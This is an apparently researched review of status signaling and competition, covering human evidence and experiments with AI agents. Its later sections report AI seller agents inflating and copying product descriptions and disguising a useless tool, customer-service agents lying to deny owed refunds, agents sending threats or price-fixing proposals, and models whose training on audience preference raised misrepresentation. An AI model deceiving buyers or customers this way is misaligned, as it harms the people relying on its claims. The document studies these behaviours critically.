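In China, where men increasingly outnumber women, competition for wives may have had a similar effect on saving. In *The Competitive Saving Motive*, Wei and Zhang (2011) argue that parents with a son save more to improve his chances of marrying. They support this with comparisons between regions and between households, and calculate that the sex imbalance could account for about half of the rise in the household saving rate from 1990 to 2007. In a 2016 summary of this work, they also attribute nearly half of the rise in house prices to the imbalance.

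Nobody assigned sex ratios to regions at random, so the measured result is only an association between sex ratios and saving. Most tellingly, saving by families with unmarried daughters appears unrelated to the local sex ratio. If rich regions simply had both more men and more saving, we would expect these families to save more there too. But the estimates for the whole country also assume that sex ratios caused the differences in saving.

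The spending in these two cases also overstates the waste. Families still own what they save, and higher house prices mostly transfer money from buyers to sellers. Time spent in a cram school is harder to recover, at least if the student attends only because others do.

### Does the taste survive without an audience?

Together, the studies provide good evidence that people pay for displays, and reasonable evidence that their spending affects others. The condition about values is harder to test. If status spending is a tactic, it should fade when nobody can see it or when it stops impressing people.

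Bursztyn and colleagues checked the first of these by looking at where 2,492 customers used their cards. Restaurants, bars and similar places accounted for 11.4% of transactions among gold-card holders with the highest credit limit, and the share was 6.1 percentage points higher among platinum holders with the lowest limit. A higher limit without a change of card made no significant difference. The type of card also made no significant difference for online purchases, which nobody else sees. Platinum holders didn't eat out noticeably more often, so they were probably using the platinum card where they would otherwise have used cash or another card. Nearly half of them owned another card that offered cash back, which they gave up by using the platinum one. Customers were not randomly assigned their cards, and people who care more about status may have been more likely to get a platinum one,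 but in either case platinum holders seem to care about being seen with the card.

In the diamond offer, customers became more interested in a replacement when the display lost its exclusivity, much as agents in Abolhasani and colleagues' simulation abandoned signals that had stopped working. The Chinese families with sons saved more where wives were scarce. In all three cases, people or agents adjusted their display to what it could do for them.

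They may still have valued standing for its own sake. Testing this would require removing the practical benefits of standing, which is much harder than making a card less exclusive.

Some of the demand may not depend on other people. Bursztyn and colleagues asked some of 405 online participants to write about something that had made them proud, and the others to summarize a film. Those who had written about their own success were then willing to pay less for a luxury-clothing voucher relative to an ordinary one. This suggests that people buy status goods partly to feel better about themselves. That motive could persist in private, but the luxury brand would still be a means to self-esteem, and writing about a proud moment can partly replace it. A similar experiment with 167 of the bank's customers found an effect in the same direction but was too small to be conclusive.

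Signaling can also become a habit. *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research for the claim that people learn signals by imitation and sometimes keep using them automatically in private. That would explain why someone dresses carefully for a day alone at home, but it wouldn't show that she would make sacrifices to keep doing it.

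The bank could run a more direct test by selling a platinum card that exists only as a number for online shopping, has the same benefits as an ordinary online card, and comes with an agreement never to mention it. Customers who paid extra for it would not be paying to impress others. If they still paid after a boost to their self-esteem, and kept paying for years, it would become more plausible that they valued the card itself than that they were using it as a tactic or needed reassurance.

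None of the experiments could have observed value drift as it happened, because they lasted weeks or a few years and the participants probably wanted to be admired before they were offered a card. The experiments show that people's existing concern for standing can extend to new objects and cost them money. The human evidence here doesn't show whether competition makes that concern stronger over generations.

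### What applies to AI agents

Much of this evidence depends on emotions that people probably evolved, such as envy, pride and shame. When a household buys a car after its neighbor wins the lottery, the neighbor's win has cost it nothing except, perhaps, its sense of keeping up. An AI seller may not have a similar feeling. It has no reason to change its display when a rival sells to someone else's customer, unless the sale affects its own business or its training or instructions have made it care about rank. A study of human neighbors therefore can't show that AI agents would compete where there is nothing to win.

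Language models learn from human writing, which often describes people envying their neighbors. They might reproduce envious behavior without the emotion behind it. In Cross and colleagues' simulations, language-model agents bid up the prices of luxury goods once they could meet and see what others wore. This could be imitation, a tactic within the simulated society, or a more lasting tendency.

AI agents can compete for scarce places without having emotions. Only one program can appear first in a list of search results, however good all the programs become, and sellers may spend heavily to put theirs first, as in the contests for a fixed prize. Badges can also lose their value among AI agents for the same reason the platinum card did. If a marketplace starts giving its "trusted seller" badge to almost everyone, the best sellers gain by finding a more exclusive one, as long as buyers draw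 sensible conclusions from who has the badge.

Neighbors who overspend also risk bankruptcy, which gives them a reason to stop that an agent spending its owner's money may lack.

The human evidence applies more closely to enhanced humans than to AI agents, because most enhancements would leave envy and pride in place. Some enhancements would also change the traits on which people most want to be ahead of others. Attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods in Solnick and Hemenway's survey. Health, the usual justification for medical intervention, was among the least positional in their later survey.

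## Enhanced humans: evidence from sport, height and embryo selection

No population of strongly enhanced humans exists, so the evidence comes by analogy from people who already use drugs, hormones or surgery to get ahead, and from parents who have begun to choose among embryos. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) point out in *The Wisdom of Nature* that an enhancement need not be desirable for the person who has it or for society.

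### Height and looks

Bostrom and Roache (2008) argue in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* that being tall may give a man social advantages, but if everybody grew three inches, nobody would be better off, despite the money spent and the medical risks taken. Health and intelligence also help people compete for jobs and partners, but a whole population can benefit from more of them, because its members would be ill less often and understand more of the world.

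Bostrom and Roache add that better thinkers could solve political problems and make scientific discoveries, which would help people who never took the enhancement. This is plausible, but the studies they cite link intelligence to a person's own income and health, not to benefits for others. The benefit to others also depends on how people use the enhancement, since a drug that helps a student cram for an entrance exam mostly changes who gets in.

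Some parents already pay to make their children taller. In 2003, US regulators approved growth hormone for healthy children who are among the shortest 1.2% for their age and sex. The pediatrician Joyce Lee and colleagues estimated in 2006 that treating such a boy would add about 4.8 centimeters to his adult height and cost about $100,000. The treatment may spare him some teasing, but eligibility depends on a child's height relative to other children. If treatment made every eligible child taller, other children would become the shortest 1.2% and would qualify once updated growth charts reflected the change.

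Cosmetic surgery is especially common in South Korea, where many employers have asked for a photograph with job applications. In a 2015 Gallup Korea survey, about three in ten women in their twenties said they had undergone it. Looks clearly affect who gets chosen there, and people copy the looks that succeed. But surgery can also spread because it gets cheaper or safer, even if nobody cares more about appearance. To detect a runaway, researchers would have to track which faces people admire over the years, as well as how many operations they have.

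### Doping

In 2011, the psychologist Rolf Ulrich and colleagues surveyed athletes at two competitions and estimated that 43.6% of those at the World Championships in Athletics and 57.1% of those at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. Official tests at the same events came back positive for only 0.5% and 3.6%, according to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*.

The survey used randomized response, a technique that lets athletes admit to doping without incriminating themselves. Each athlete answers either the doping question or a harmless one, such as whether a birthday falls in spring, and only the athlete knows which. Suppose two thirds get the doping question, and half of the rest would say yes to the harmless one. If 46% of all answers are yes, about 17 of those percentage points come from the harmless question. The other 29 come from the two thirds asked about doping,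 and 29 divided by two thirds is about 44, so about 44% of athletes have doped.

A second survey at the same events, reported in *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022), gave much lower figures. Athletes saw five statements and said only how many were true. Four were about birthdays and each had an even chance of being true, while the fifth was about doping. Athletes who hadn't doped should therefore average two, and the amount by which the overall average exceeded two estimates the share who had. The estimate was 21.2% at the World Championships and 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games.

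The same athletes at the World Championships answered both surveys, so differences between athletes can't explain the gap. A statistical check suggested that about 32% of them hadn't followed the instructions in the second survey. Petróczi and colleagues also describe a comparison by James and colleagues, in which the two methods gave 55.4% and 12.8% for the same participants. Across 19 studies of elite sport that used such indirect methods, estimates ranged from 0 to 58%, and most were below 25%. Doping is therefore probably much more common than positive tests suggest, but nobody knows whether it involves a tenth of elite athletes or half. The studies also define doping differently and cover different periods, so they can't show whether it is increasing.

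A small example shows why athletes might dope even if they would all prefer a clean sport. Two equally good runners compete for a prize worth 100. A runner who dopes against a clean rival wins 80% of the time, and doping does 20 worth of damage to her health. Her expected payoffs are:

| | Rival stays clean | Rival dopes |
|---|---|---|
| She stays clean | 50 | 20 |
| She dopes | 60 | 30 |

Each athlete gains 10 by doping, whether or not her rival dopes. Both therefore dope and end up with 30 each, although they would have had 50 each if neither doped.

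Drug testing can change this if the expected penalty exceeds 10. If 43.6% of athletes dope and 0.5% test positive, a doper has about a 1.1% chance of getting caught at the event, and the penalty would have to be worth almost nine prizes. With the lower estimate of 21.2%, it would have to be worth about four. Athletes are also tested during the rest of the year, so the penalty needed is actually lower.

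Doping shows that people will accept harm to win a contest for rank, but not that they come to value the display itself. Athletes who dope usually wanted to win before they took any drugs. Still, the values common among a sport's athletes could shift as some leave and others join. Bostrom and Roache discuss the philosopher Michael Sandel's worry about an arms race in which athletes who refuse to enhance fall behind. Success would then depend partly on a willingness to sacrifice long-term health. If athletes unwilling to do so dropped out, elite sport would fill up with people who care more about winning than about their health.

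### What embryo selection can do

Parents who use embryo selection rank their embryos by polygenic score, a prediction of a trait that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The expected gain from one round depends on how accurate the score is and how many embryos there are. For IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, it is roughly

gain = 15 × b × 0.71 × i

Here b is how many standard deviations the trait rises for each standard deviation of the score when siblings are compared. The factor 0.71 accounts for siblings' scores varying less than those of unrelated people. The last term, i, is how many standard deviations the best of several random draws lies above the average. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

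With b = 0.2 and five embryos, the formula gives 2.5 IQ points, the same average gain that *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) estimated for the technology of the time. That paper also estimated a gain in height of about 2.5 centimeters. With b = 0.45, an optimistic value for current scores, the gain in IQ is 2.7 points from two embryos, 5.6 from five and 7.3 from ten. These are averages, and a particular child may differ greatly from the prediction. The 2019 paper found that in large families, the child with the highest score for height usually isn't the tallest.

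Companies already sell such predictions. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reported in December 2026 that Nucleus Genomics, a US company, predicts height, body mass index, hair color, eye color and intelligence, and screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's model projects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest embryos, choosing the highest instead of a random one would gain about half that on average, or 7 points. An image of the company's app in Noema's *Optimized Offspring* shows only "+2 points".

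The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) advises clinics not to offer polygenic screening, even for diseases, because its benefits remain unproven. It also rejects using such tests to select for traits like height and intelligence. Many rounds of in vitro fertilization produce too few embryos for a ranking to make much difference, and nobody can check the predictions for adult traits until the children grow up.

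### Would parents follow one another?

Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that embryo-screening companies such as Herasight pressure parents to help their children compete from the start of life. Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, tested whether people would be more willing to use the technology if others did. They surveyed 6,823 Americans and asked some of them to imagine that they were already having in vitro fertilization and could add safe, free embryo screening that would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. On average, these respondents said they were 43% likely to use it.

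This benefit is positional, like that of three extra inches of height. If every family used the screening and the colleges didn't expand, 3% of children would still get in. Any real benefit would have to come from what the children did with their extra ability.

Meyer and colleagues told some respondents that nine in ten people having babies used the screening, and others that one in ten did. The first group was 5 percentage points more willing to use it. The effect was 4 points for both gene editing and test preparation courses for college admissions, so pressure to keep up doesn't seem to be limited to genetics.

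An effect of this size is too small to cause a runaway increase in use, which would require each additional user to attract at least one other. An 80-point difference in use changed willingness by 5 points, one sixteenth as much. If real use responded in the same way, 10 extra points of use would attract 0.6 more, those would attract 0.04 more, and the total increase would level off at about 10.7 points. The real effect could be larger, however, because people probably feel less pressure from a number in a survey than from a classroom full of screened children.

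Opinions about polygenic embryo screening also change easily. In a US survey led by researchers at Harvard Medical School, only about a third of respondents approved of using it to predict traits unrelated to disease. Overall approval was 28 percentage points lower among people who first read a list of possible concerns, including pressure to use the technology (MedBound Times, *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF*).

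People's answers about embryo testing may also understate how much they would use the results. Edmond Awad and colleagues surveyed 1,467 Americans in a study described in the University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*, from August 2026. Of those asked about testing, 79% were willing to test for heart disease and 65% for low IQ. Other participants chose between pairs of embryos using genetic information. A raised chance of heart disease made an embryo 40 percentage points less likely to be chosen, and a raised chance of low IQ made it 32 points less likely. These choices were hypothetical, and people who would avoid a low IQ might not seek a high one.

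### Two routes to changed values

Parents who select traits that impress others could indirectly change a population's values. The traits Nucleus sells are physical features and abilities, and a child selected for height or intelligence could still grow up to care about anything. But the runaway models suggest that taste and display can reinforce each other if they run in the same families. In Meyer and colleagues' survey, people with a college degree were 48% likely to use the screening, compared with 40% for people without one. If educated parents pass on genes associated with schooling as well as an admiration for it, taste and display will be positively correlated. Meyer and colleagues warn that the gains could accumulate in such families over several generations.

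Medicine may also remove some of the natural limits on exaggerated traits. Bostrom and Sandberg note that the width of the birth canal once limited the size of babies' heads, and that cesarean sections have partly lifted this limit. In the runaway equations, lifting such a limit means a smaller survival penalty for display, which makes a runaway easier.

Parents could also select for dispositions directly. In Awad and colleagues' study, a raised chance of antisocial behavior made an embryo 36 points less likely to be chosen, almost as large an effect as that of heart disease. Such selection would favor more considerate children, much as Nesse proposed that choosing generous partners once favored kindness. Parents who wanted their children to win might instead select for ambition, if a score could predict it.

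The second route is for people to change their own motives or personality. Bostrom and Roache describe patients of the psychiatrist Peter Kramer who had recovered from depression but wanted to go back on Prozac because it had made them feel "better than well". Shy patients had become more assertive, and some said the drug had helped them find their true selves. Someone who took such a drug to impress clients might likewise come to see her new assertiveness as part of who she is. She would then have little reason to stop taking it when she no longer needed to impress them.

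Kramer's patients weren't trying to beat rivals, and their reports can't show how common such changes are. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* cites a survey of about 3,000 triathletes in which an estimated 15.1% had used illicit or prescription substances in the past year to improve attention, memory or similar abilities. But better concentration helps people pursue whatever they already want. We lack evidence that people change their motives in order to compete, and that the new motives outlast the competition. A study could follow salespeople who take a drug to become more outgoing, and see whether those who retire keep taking it and keep trying to impress people.

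The two routes also differ greatly in speed, and both are slower than copying software:

| Change | Time for one round | What it changes | How closely others can copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that affects mood or drive | Weeks | The user's own temperament, perhaps only while she takes it | Effects differ between users |
| Embryo selection | About 25 to 30 years | The child's inherited tendencies | A small average shift, with a lot of chance |
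| Copying an AI agent | Seconds for a prompt, longer for large files of weights | Whatever the prompt or weights determine | Exactly |

In *Embryo selection*, the independent writer Gwern doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use the technology, because it requires in vitro fertilization. If 10% of parents used it and their children each gained 7.3 IQ points, the population average would rise by about 0.7 points per generation. Lab-made eggs could provide many more embryos, but even with 100, the formula gives a gain of only 12 points per child. AI sellers that copied the most successful among them once a day would go through about 11,000 rounds of copying in one 30-year human generation.

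This delay also makes it hard for parents to follow a fashion, because tastes may change several times before the child grows up.

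## Experiments in which AI agents compete to be chosen

Each round of embryo selection takes a human generation, but in three days in September 2026, Tang and colleagues ran two dozen markets in which AI sellers competed for twenty rounds. The products were real, and the researchers had measured what each one could do, so they could check every boast against those measurements.

### A market for data tools

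The products were scrapers, which are programs that collect data from websites. Vendors sell them through an online store called Apify. Tang and colleagues searched the store for "amazon" and "instagram" and took the ten most used suitable tools for each platform. All ten Amazon tools advertised Amazon data, but only two were product scrapers. Others collected data from search results, bestseller lists or reviews, and one was a database of sellers' contact details.

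Each buyer had one question, such as what a particular product's bestseller rank was. Each platform had 360 questions, covering twelve fields (such as price, rating or follower count) for each of thirty products or accounts. Before opening the markets, the researchers ran every tool on every product or account to learn which questions it could answer. On Amazon, the best tool could answ 92% of the questions, while four tools could answer none. A buyer choosing at random would succeed 28% of the time, and one who always chose the best tool for its question would succeed 98% of the time.

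The buyers were two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. For each question, a buyer with no memory of earlier questions saw ten tool descriptions of at most 300 characters each, in random order and under code names. It saw no prices, reviews or vendor names, and it couldn't try a tool before choosing.

Each tool had its own seller agent, which received the vendor's original description, the inputs the tool accepted and one real record of the tool's output. The seller also received all ten current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the last round. Its prompt gave it one objective, to be selected more often in the next round, and allowed it to rewrite or keep its description. The prompt did not include a request for honesty or a suggestion to exaggerate.

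Each market had ten sellers, all running on the same model. There were 20 markets, one for each combination of five seller models, two buyer agents and two platforms. Each market began with the vendors' own descriptions, which then went through nineteen rounds of rewriting. The buyers made 166,320 choices, including those in four repeat runs.

### Claimed, unsupported and overclaimed fields

A description claims a field if it says the tool returns that field. Vague phrases such as "complete data" don't count. The claim is unsupported if the field is missing from the output record the seller saw. The field is overclaimed if the tool returned it for fewer than half of the thirty products or accounts.

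Tang and colleagues use unsupported claims to measure honesty and overclaimed fields to measure accuracy. Suppose a seller's sample record includes a sales rank, but the tool finds the rank for only five products in thirty. If the seller advertises sales ranks, it is overclaiming, even though the sample record supports the claim.

The honesty measure is a little strict because it also penalizes a seller that only repeats an unsupported claim from its vendor. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model that was also one of the five sellers, did the counting. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, repeated the count on samples of the descriptions and matched at least 97% of Gemini's decisions.

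| | Vendors' originals | Four other seller models, at the end | Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed fields per description, Amazon | 0.4 | 0.9 to 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Overclaimed fields per description, Instagram | 0.2 | 0.4 to 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Unsupported claims per description, Amazon | 0.5 | 0.8 or less | 4.7 |
| Unsupported claims per description, Instagram | 0.0 | 0.8 or less | 3.3 |
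| Questions that buyers got answered, Amazon | 87% to 89% | 83% to 94% | 29% to 31% |
| Questions that buyers got answered, Instagram | 74% to 80% | 75% to 93% | 40% |

### Useful advertising and empty claims

In all 20 markets, the descriptions ended up claiming more fields than the vendors' originals. Every seller model added some fields that the tools usually failed to return, but sellers running on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mostly added fields that their sample records contained. Much of the growth in claims was useful to buyers, because a list of specific fields helps them match a tool to a question. As a result, buyers in eleven of these four models' sixteen markets got more answers than they had from the vendors' descriptions.

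With Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers' sample records lacked about half of the fields the sellers claimed to provide. The sellers also copied the wording of the most popular tools. In one Amazon round, six tools' descriptions opened with the same sentence as the product scraper they had copied. Once the descriptions looked alike, buyers chose the first tool listed for 61% to 79% of questions. The list order was random, so this was much like choosing at random. Buyers' success rate fell from about 89% to 30% on Amazon and from 77% to 40% on Instagram, and random choice there would give 35%.

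The database of sellers' contact details shows why a seller might do this. It couldn't answer any of the 360 questions, and buyers ignored it as long as its description was accurate. In the market with Gemini sellers and Claude Code as the buyer, its seller began presenting it as a product scraper in round four, and buyers then chose it up to 53 times a round. The seller twice went back to describing it as a contact database, and both times buyers stopped choosing it until the seller copied the product scrapers again. Under the four other seller models, the tool ended the run with an accurate description and no customers.

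The inflation changed which sellers won, but sellers as a group gained nothing, because there were always 360 questions to share among them. The four weakest tools on each platform had no customers under the vendors' descriptions, but under Gemini's they won between 867 and 1,926 of the 7,200 choices in a market. The best Amazon tool's share of choices fell from 63% to 11%.

A good tool could lose customers even when its rivals stayed fairly honest, though this did little harm to buyers. With GPT-5.6 Sol writing the Amazon descriptions, the best tool ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices but only 8% of Codex's. Codex's success rate fell by only a few points, because most of the choices the best tool lost went to other tools that could answer the questions.

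Lipnowski and Ravid's theory of cheap talk fits the Gemini markets well, because sellers who only wanted to be chosen ended up telling buyers almost nothing about quality. The other four models had the same incentive, but their descriptions stayed informative. The difference must have come from the models or from the software around them, since each model ran inside its own company's agent program.

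In Tang and colleagues' markets, descriptions varied and were copied, but no market mixed sellers run by different models. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if one seller that inflated its descriptions competed with nine restrained ones. That seller might take customers from all nine. If vendors then switched to whichever model was selling best, the least restrained model would spread by selection, even though no model had changed its behavior.

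### One added sentence

Tang and colleagues then changed the seller's instructions and reran the Amazon market for ten rounds, with Claude Code as the buyer. One version added a sentence telling sellers to describe only what their tool returns. Another replaced the objective with a statement that the seller's revenue depended entirely on how often buyers selected its tool. The results for the Gemini sellers, averaged over the last five rounds, were:

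| Instruction | Unsupported claims per description | Questions that buyers got answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original objective | 3.9 | 41% |
| Original objective plus a request for accuracy | 0.8 | 94% |
| Revenue depends entirely on being selected | 5.4 | 30% |

The Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when asked to be accurate, so they could evidently tell which claims their evidence supported. This also suggests that their exaggeration was closer to a tactic than to a value, but the inference is weak, since a model trained to follow instructions might drop even a behavior it preferred. Each new instruction had only one run. GPT-5.6 Sol sellers behaved almost the same under all three instructions, and buyers succeeded on 92% or 93% of questions.

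A vendor who profits from exaggeration has little reason to tell its agent to be honest, and the instruction may not always work. Tang and colleagues cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which merchant agents, told to beat a rival, claimed attributes their products lacked even when they were also told to be honest.

### Training on what audiences prefer

Unlike the tool-market experiments, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) changed the models' weights. It used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. The prompts told them to stay faithful to the source material.

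A model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty audience members, who each commented on the messages and picked one. El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning the model had written before it. In a second version, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. Both versions resemble one generation of selection, in which the winning text shapes the next version of the model.

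El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task and used another language model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for problems. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after the second kind of training, with the relative change in brackets.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% (+39.6%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14.0%) |
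| Populist language in campaign speeches | 26.69% → 29.87% (+11.9%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| "Disinformation" in campaign speeches | 5.70% → 7.23% (+26.8%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| "Disinformation" in social media posts | 1.66% → 4.79% (+188.6%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16.3%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+39.8%) |

Qwen's 188.6% rise was an increase from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's rate on the same task fell. Even after training, Qwen produced fewer such posts than Llama did before or after, so the choice of model mattered more than the training.

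"Disinformation" is also broad here, because GPT-4o flagged any number or statistic that the source didn't contain. This catches real errors, such as a post that gave 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78, but it would also catch a harmless figure that the model had added from general knowledge.

Winning and misleading were less closely linked than the paper's title implies. After training, Qwen's sales pitches beat its original ones in only 50.5% of the simulated choices, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose. Llama's posts became more popular but contained invented figures less often. El and Zou's abstract reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but in their tables the gain is Llama's, and the rise comes from a version of Qwen that gained about 2.4 percentage points.

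El and Zou repeated the training with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language rose again, by an average of 18% and 19% respectively. Campaign disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The findings about sales pitches and populism are therefore the most reliable, though misrepresentation in sales pitches remained rare.

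Real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated audience. El and Zou's statistical test treated all 925 answers as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs of texts, so the result is less certain than the reported significance implies.

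This check covered only one model and one task. It shows that training with a simulated audience can teach a model to persuade real people, but participants weren't asked to judge whether the descriptions were true. We don't know whether the misleading details or livelier prose persuaded them.

Both models are also far weaker than the commercial agents in the tool markets. Their results show that training on an audience's choices can make a model less accurate, but they are a poor guide to how often a current model would mislead customers after similar training.

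### How much depends on the model

Three other studies from 2026 support the finding that some AI agents make false claims when they have something to gain, without anyone telling them to lie. They also found large differences between models or between versions of the same market.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, tested 18 models as customer-service agents. In a typical case, a customer was entitled to a refund that the company would prefer not to pay. Before the conversation, the researchers asked the model a neutral question to confirm that it knew what the customer was owed. They then gave it a private business objective that favored denying the claim, without mentioning lying.

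GPT-5.5 never lied under this incentive, Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 52% to 54% of cases. Across all 18 models, agents lied in about a quarter of cases on average, and in 69% when the researchers told them to deny the entitlement and invent a reason. How often a model lied when instructed poorly predicted how often it lied under the incentive alone. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in about 87% of cases when instructed to and in 9% to 16% when not.

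The study shows that an incentive can be enough to make agents lie, even when they have no rivals. It didn't test how competition affects lying.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that did have rivals. Usually four agents ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year and could email one another. The researchers classified 12.6% of 2,583 emails as misaligned, meaning they contained false factual claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. Rates for the 13 models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, though some are based on only a few dozen emails. More capable models were neither more nor less likely to send such emails.

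About two thirds of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, and many of these may have been mistakes. Li and colleagues had summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 of the false claims, and found no confirmed intent to deceive behind any of them. The summaries are incomplete, so this doesn't rule out deliberate lies. An agent that misstated its own payments in an email to a competitor may just have been careless, since its bank record would have shown the correct information in all 137 cases of false claims about payments. Liu and colleagues' preliminary question avoids this difficulty, because the agent's answer shows that it knew the truth shortly before denying it.

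The odds that an email was misaligned also fell by about 10% every thirty days of the simulated year, which would leave them at about a quarter of their starting value by the end. The same trend appeared within individual agents, so it can't be fully explained by some agents going bankrupt and dropping out. Continued competition therefore doesn't always make agents behave worse. One difference from the tool markets may be that a vending agent couldn't see which of its rivals' emails had worked, whereas every tool seller knew which descriptions were winning.

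Misaligned emails did seem to provoke misaligned replies. If at least one of a rival's last five emails was misaligned, the odds of a misaligned reply were 65% higher. This is a correlation, but it held when the researchers compared each agent with its own usual behavior.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which sellers could advertise high quality and deliver low quality. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an older model. The platform fixed the price of goods advertised as high quality at $8. A high-quality good cost $4 to make and a low-quality one cost $2, so lying raised the profit on each sale from $4 to $6. Buyers could rate sellers after each purchase.

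In Lei and colleagues' experiment, sellers passed off an average of 45.8 low-quality goods as high-quality ones in each run, about 13% of all sales. A seller interested only in profit would have done so every time, because buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, whatever the ratings. This also meant that sellers weren't really competing to be chosen, since lying increased their margin but didn't affect whether they made a sale.

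The amount of lying also varied widely between versions of this market. Another set of runs under ratings alone averaged 131.6 falsely advertised goods per run. When sellers could talk to one another and received alarming news about fees, price wars or debts, the number was below 10. When sellers could instead back their claims with a deposit they would lose if a buyer proved them wrong, and received no such news, it fell from 45.8 to 14.0. Each version was run only five times, so the results are better evidence that the rules affect lying than of how often such sellers lie.

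The studies seem to disagree about the effect of training. Liu and colleagues significantly reduced lying in some models by fine-tuning them toward honesty, but training that favored the company did not significantly increase it. El and Zou found more misrepresentation after training models on what audiences preferred. However, most of the increases they measured in sales pitches were about half a percentage point or less, and the largest was 1.1 points. Liu and colleagues had 64 relevant conversations for each model at each level of customer trust, too few to detect changes that small. The studies also rewarded different things. El and Zou's training rewarded persuading an audience, while Liu and colleagues' company-favoring training rewarded protecting the company's money.

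### Who pays for the display

None of these experiments tested whether an AI agent would sacrifice anything to advertise itself. Writing a description took a seller almost no resources: Tang and colleagues' 4,920 seller sessions, including the reruns, cost $239 at list prices, about five cents each. A seller couldn't neglect its tool to write better descriptions, because it had no control over the tool. The vending agents had limited money, but their emails were free. The results are about exaggerated claims that took little effort or money to make, and they don't show that competition could lead AI agents to burden themselves as a peacock does with its tail.

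The tool markets also couldn't produce a runaway, because the buyers ran on the same models throughout and never came to prefer longer lists of fields. The sellers couldn't develop a lasting habit during the experiment either, since each one started every round without memory. Any disposition the Gemini sellers had to exaggerate was there from the first round. They inherited text from earlier rounds and copied from one another, and only that text grew.

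El and Zou's training changed the models, and the changes carried over to products and candidates the models hadn't seen before. But every test prompt still asked for a text that would win customers, votes or likes. If the trained Llama also invented details when asked for a plain summary that wasn't competing with others, that would be evidence of a habit. Showing that it had acquired a value would take more, such as evidence that it kept embellishing when doing so put it at a disadvantage.

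The Gemini markets meet the conditions about choosing and copying, and they partly meet the one about cost, because buyers ended up with fewer answers. With the vendors' descriptions, buyers failed to get answers to about 11% of Amazon questions, and by the end they failed on about 70%. These failures didn't hurt the sellers, because each question went to a new buyer with no memory of which tools had failed before.

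## Experiments in which strategies and tastes are passed on

Every seller in Tang and colleagues' tool markets survived to the last round, and the buyers' tastes never changed. In other experiments, unsuccessful agents die out, or agents can rewrite their own instructions or influence what others want. No experiment has yet combined all three in one population, so the evidence on copying comes from separate experiments.

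### The evolving arithmetic market

Pilgrim and colleagues ran the cleanest test of selection, because their agents could not plan for it. Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer it submitted, right or wrong, to a problem with five-digit multiplications. In one market, each wrong answer led to a fine of 500, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced, so they broke even at 100 tokens per answer.

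When an agent went bankrupt, its replacement received a reworded version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The first agents were right 37% of the time and used about 310 tokens per problem, so in either market the average agent lost more than 200 units a round and was likely to go bankrupt within about five rounds.

By round 25, accuracy had risen to 94% in the market with fines and fallen to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. Prompts in the market with fines had come to include instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". The average agent in the token market still used 160 tokens at the end and was losing 60 units a round, so selection for short answers had not finished.

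Repeated rewriting can push text in a consistent direction even if nobody selects among the results. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a language model rewrote computer programs 300 times in a row, and the programs tended to converge even though the experimenters kept every valid version. Pilgrim and colleagues measured this effect with a neutral version of their market, which had no payments or fines and in which they removed and copied agents at random.

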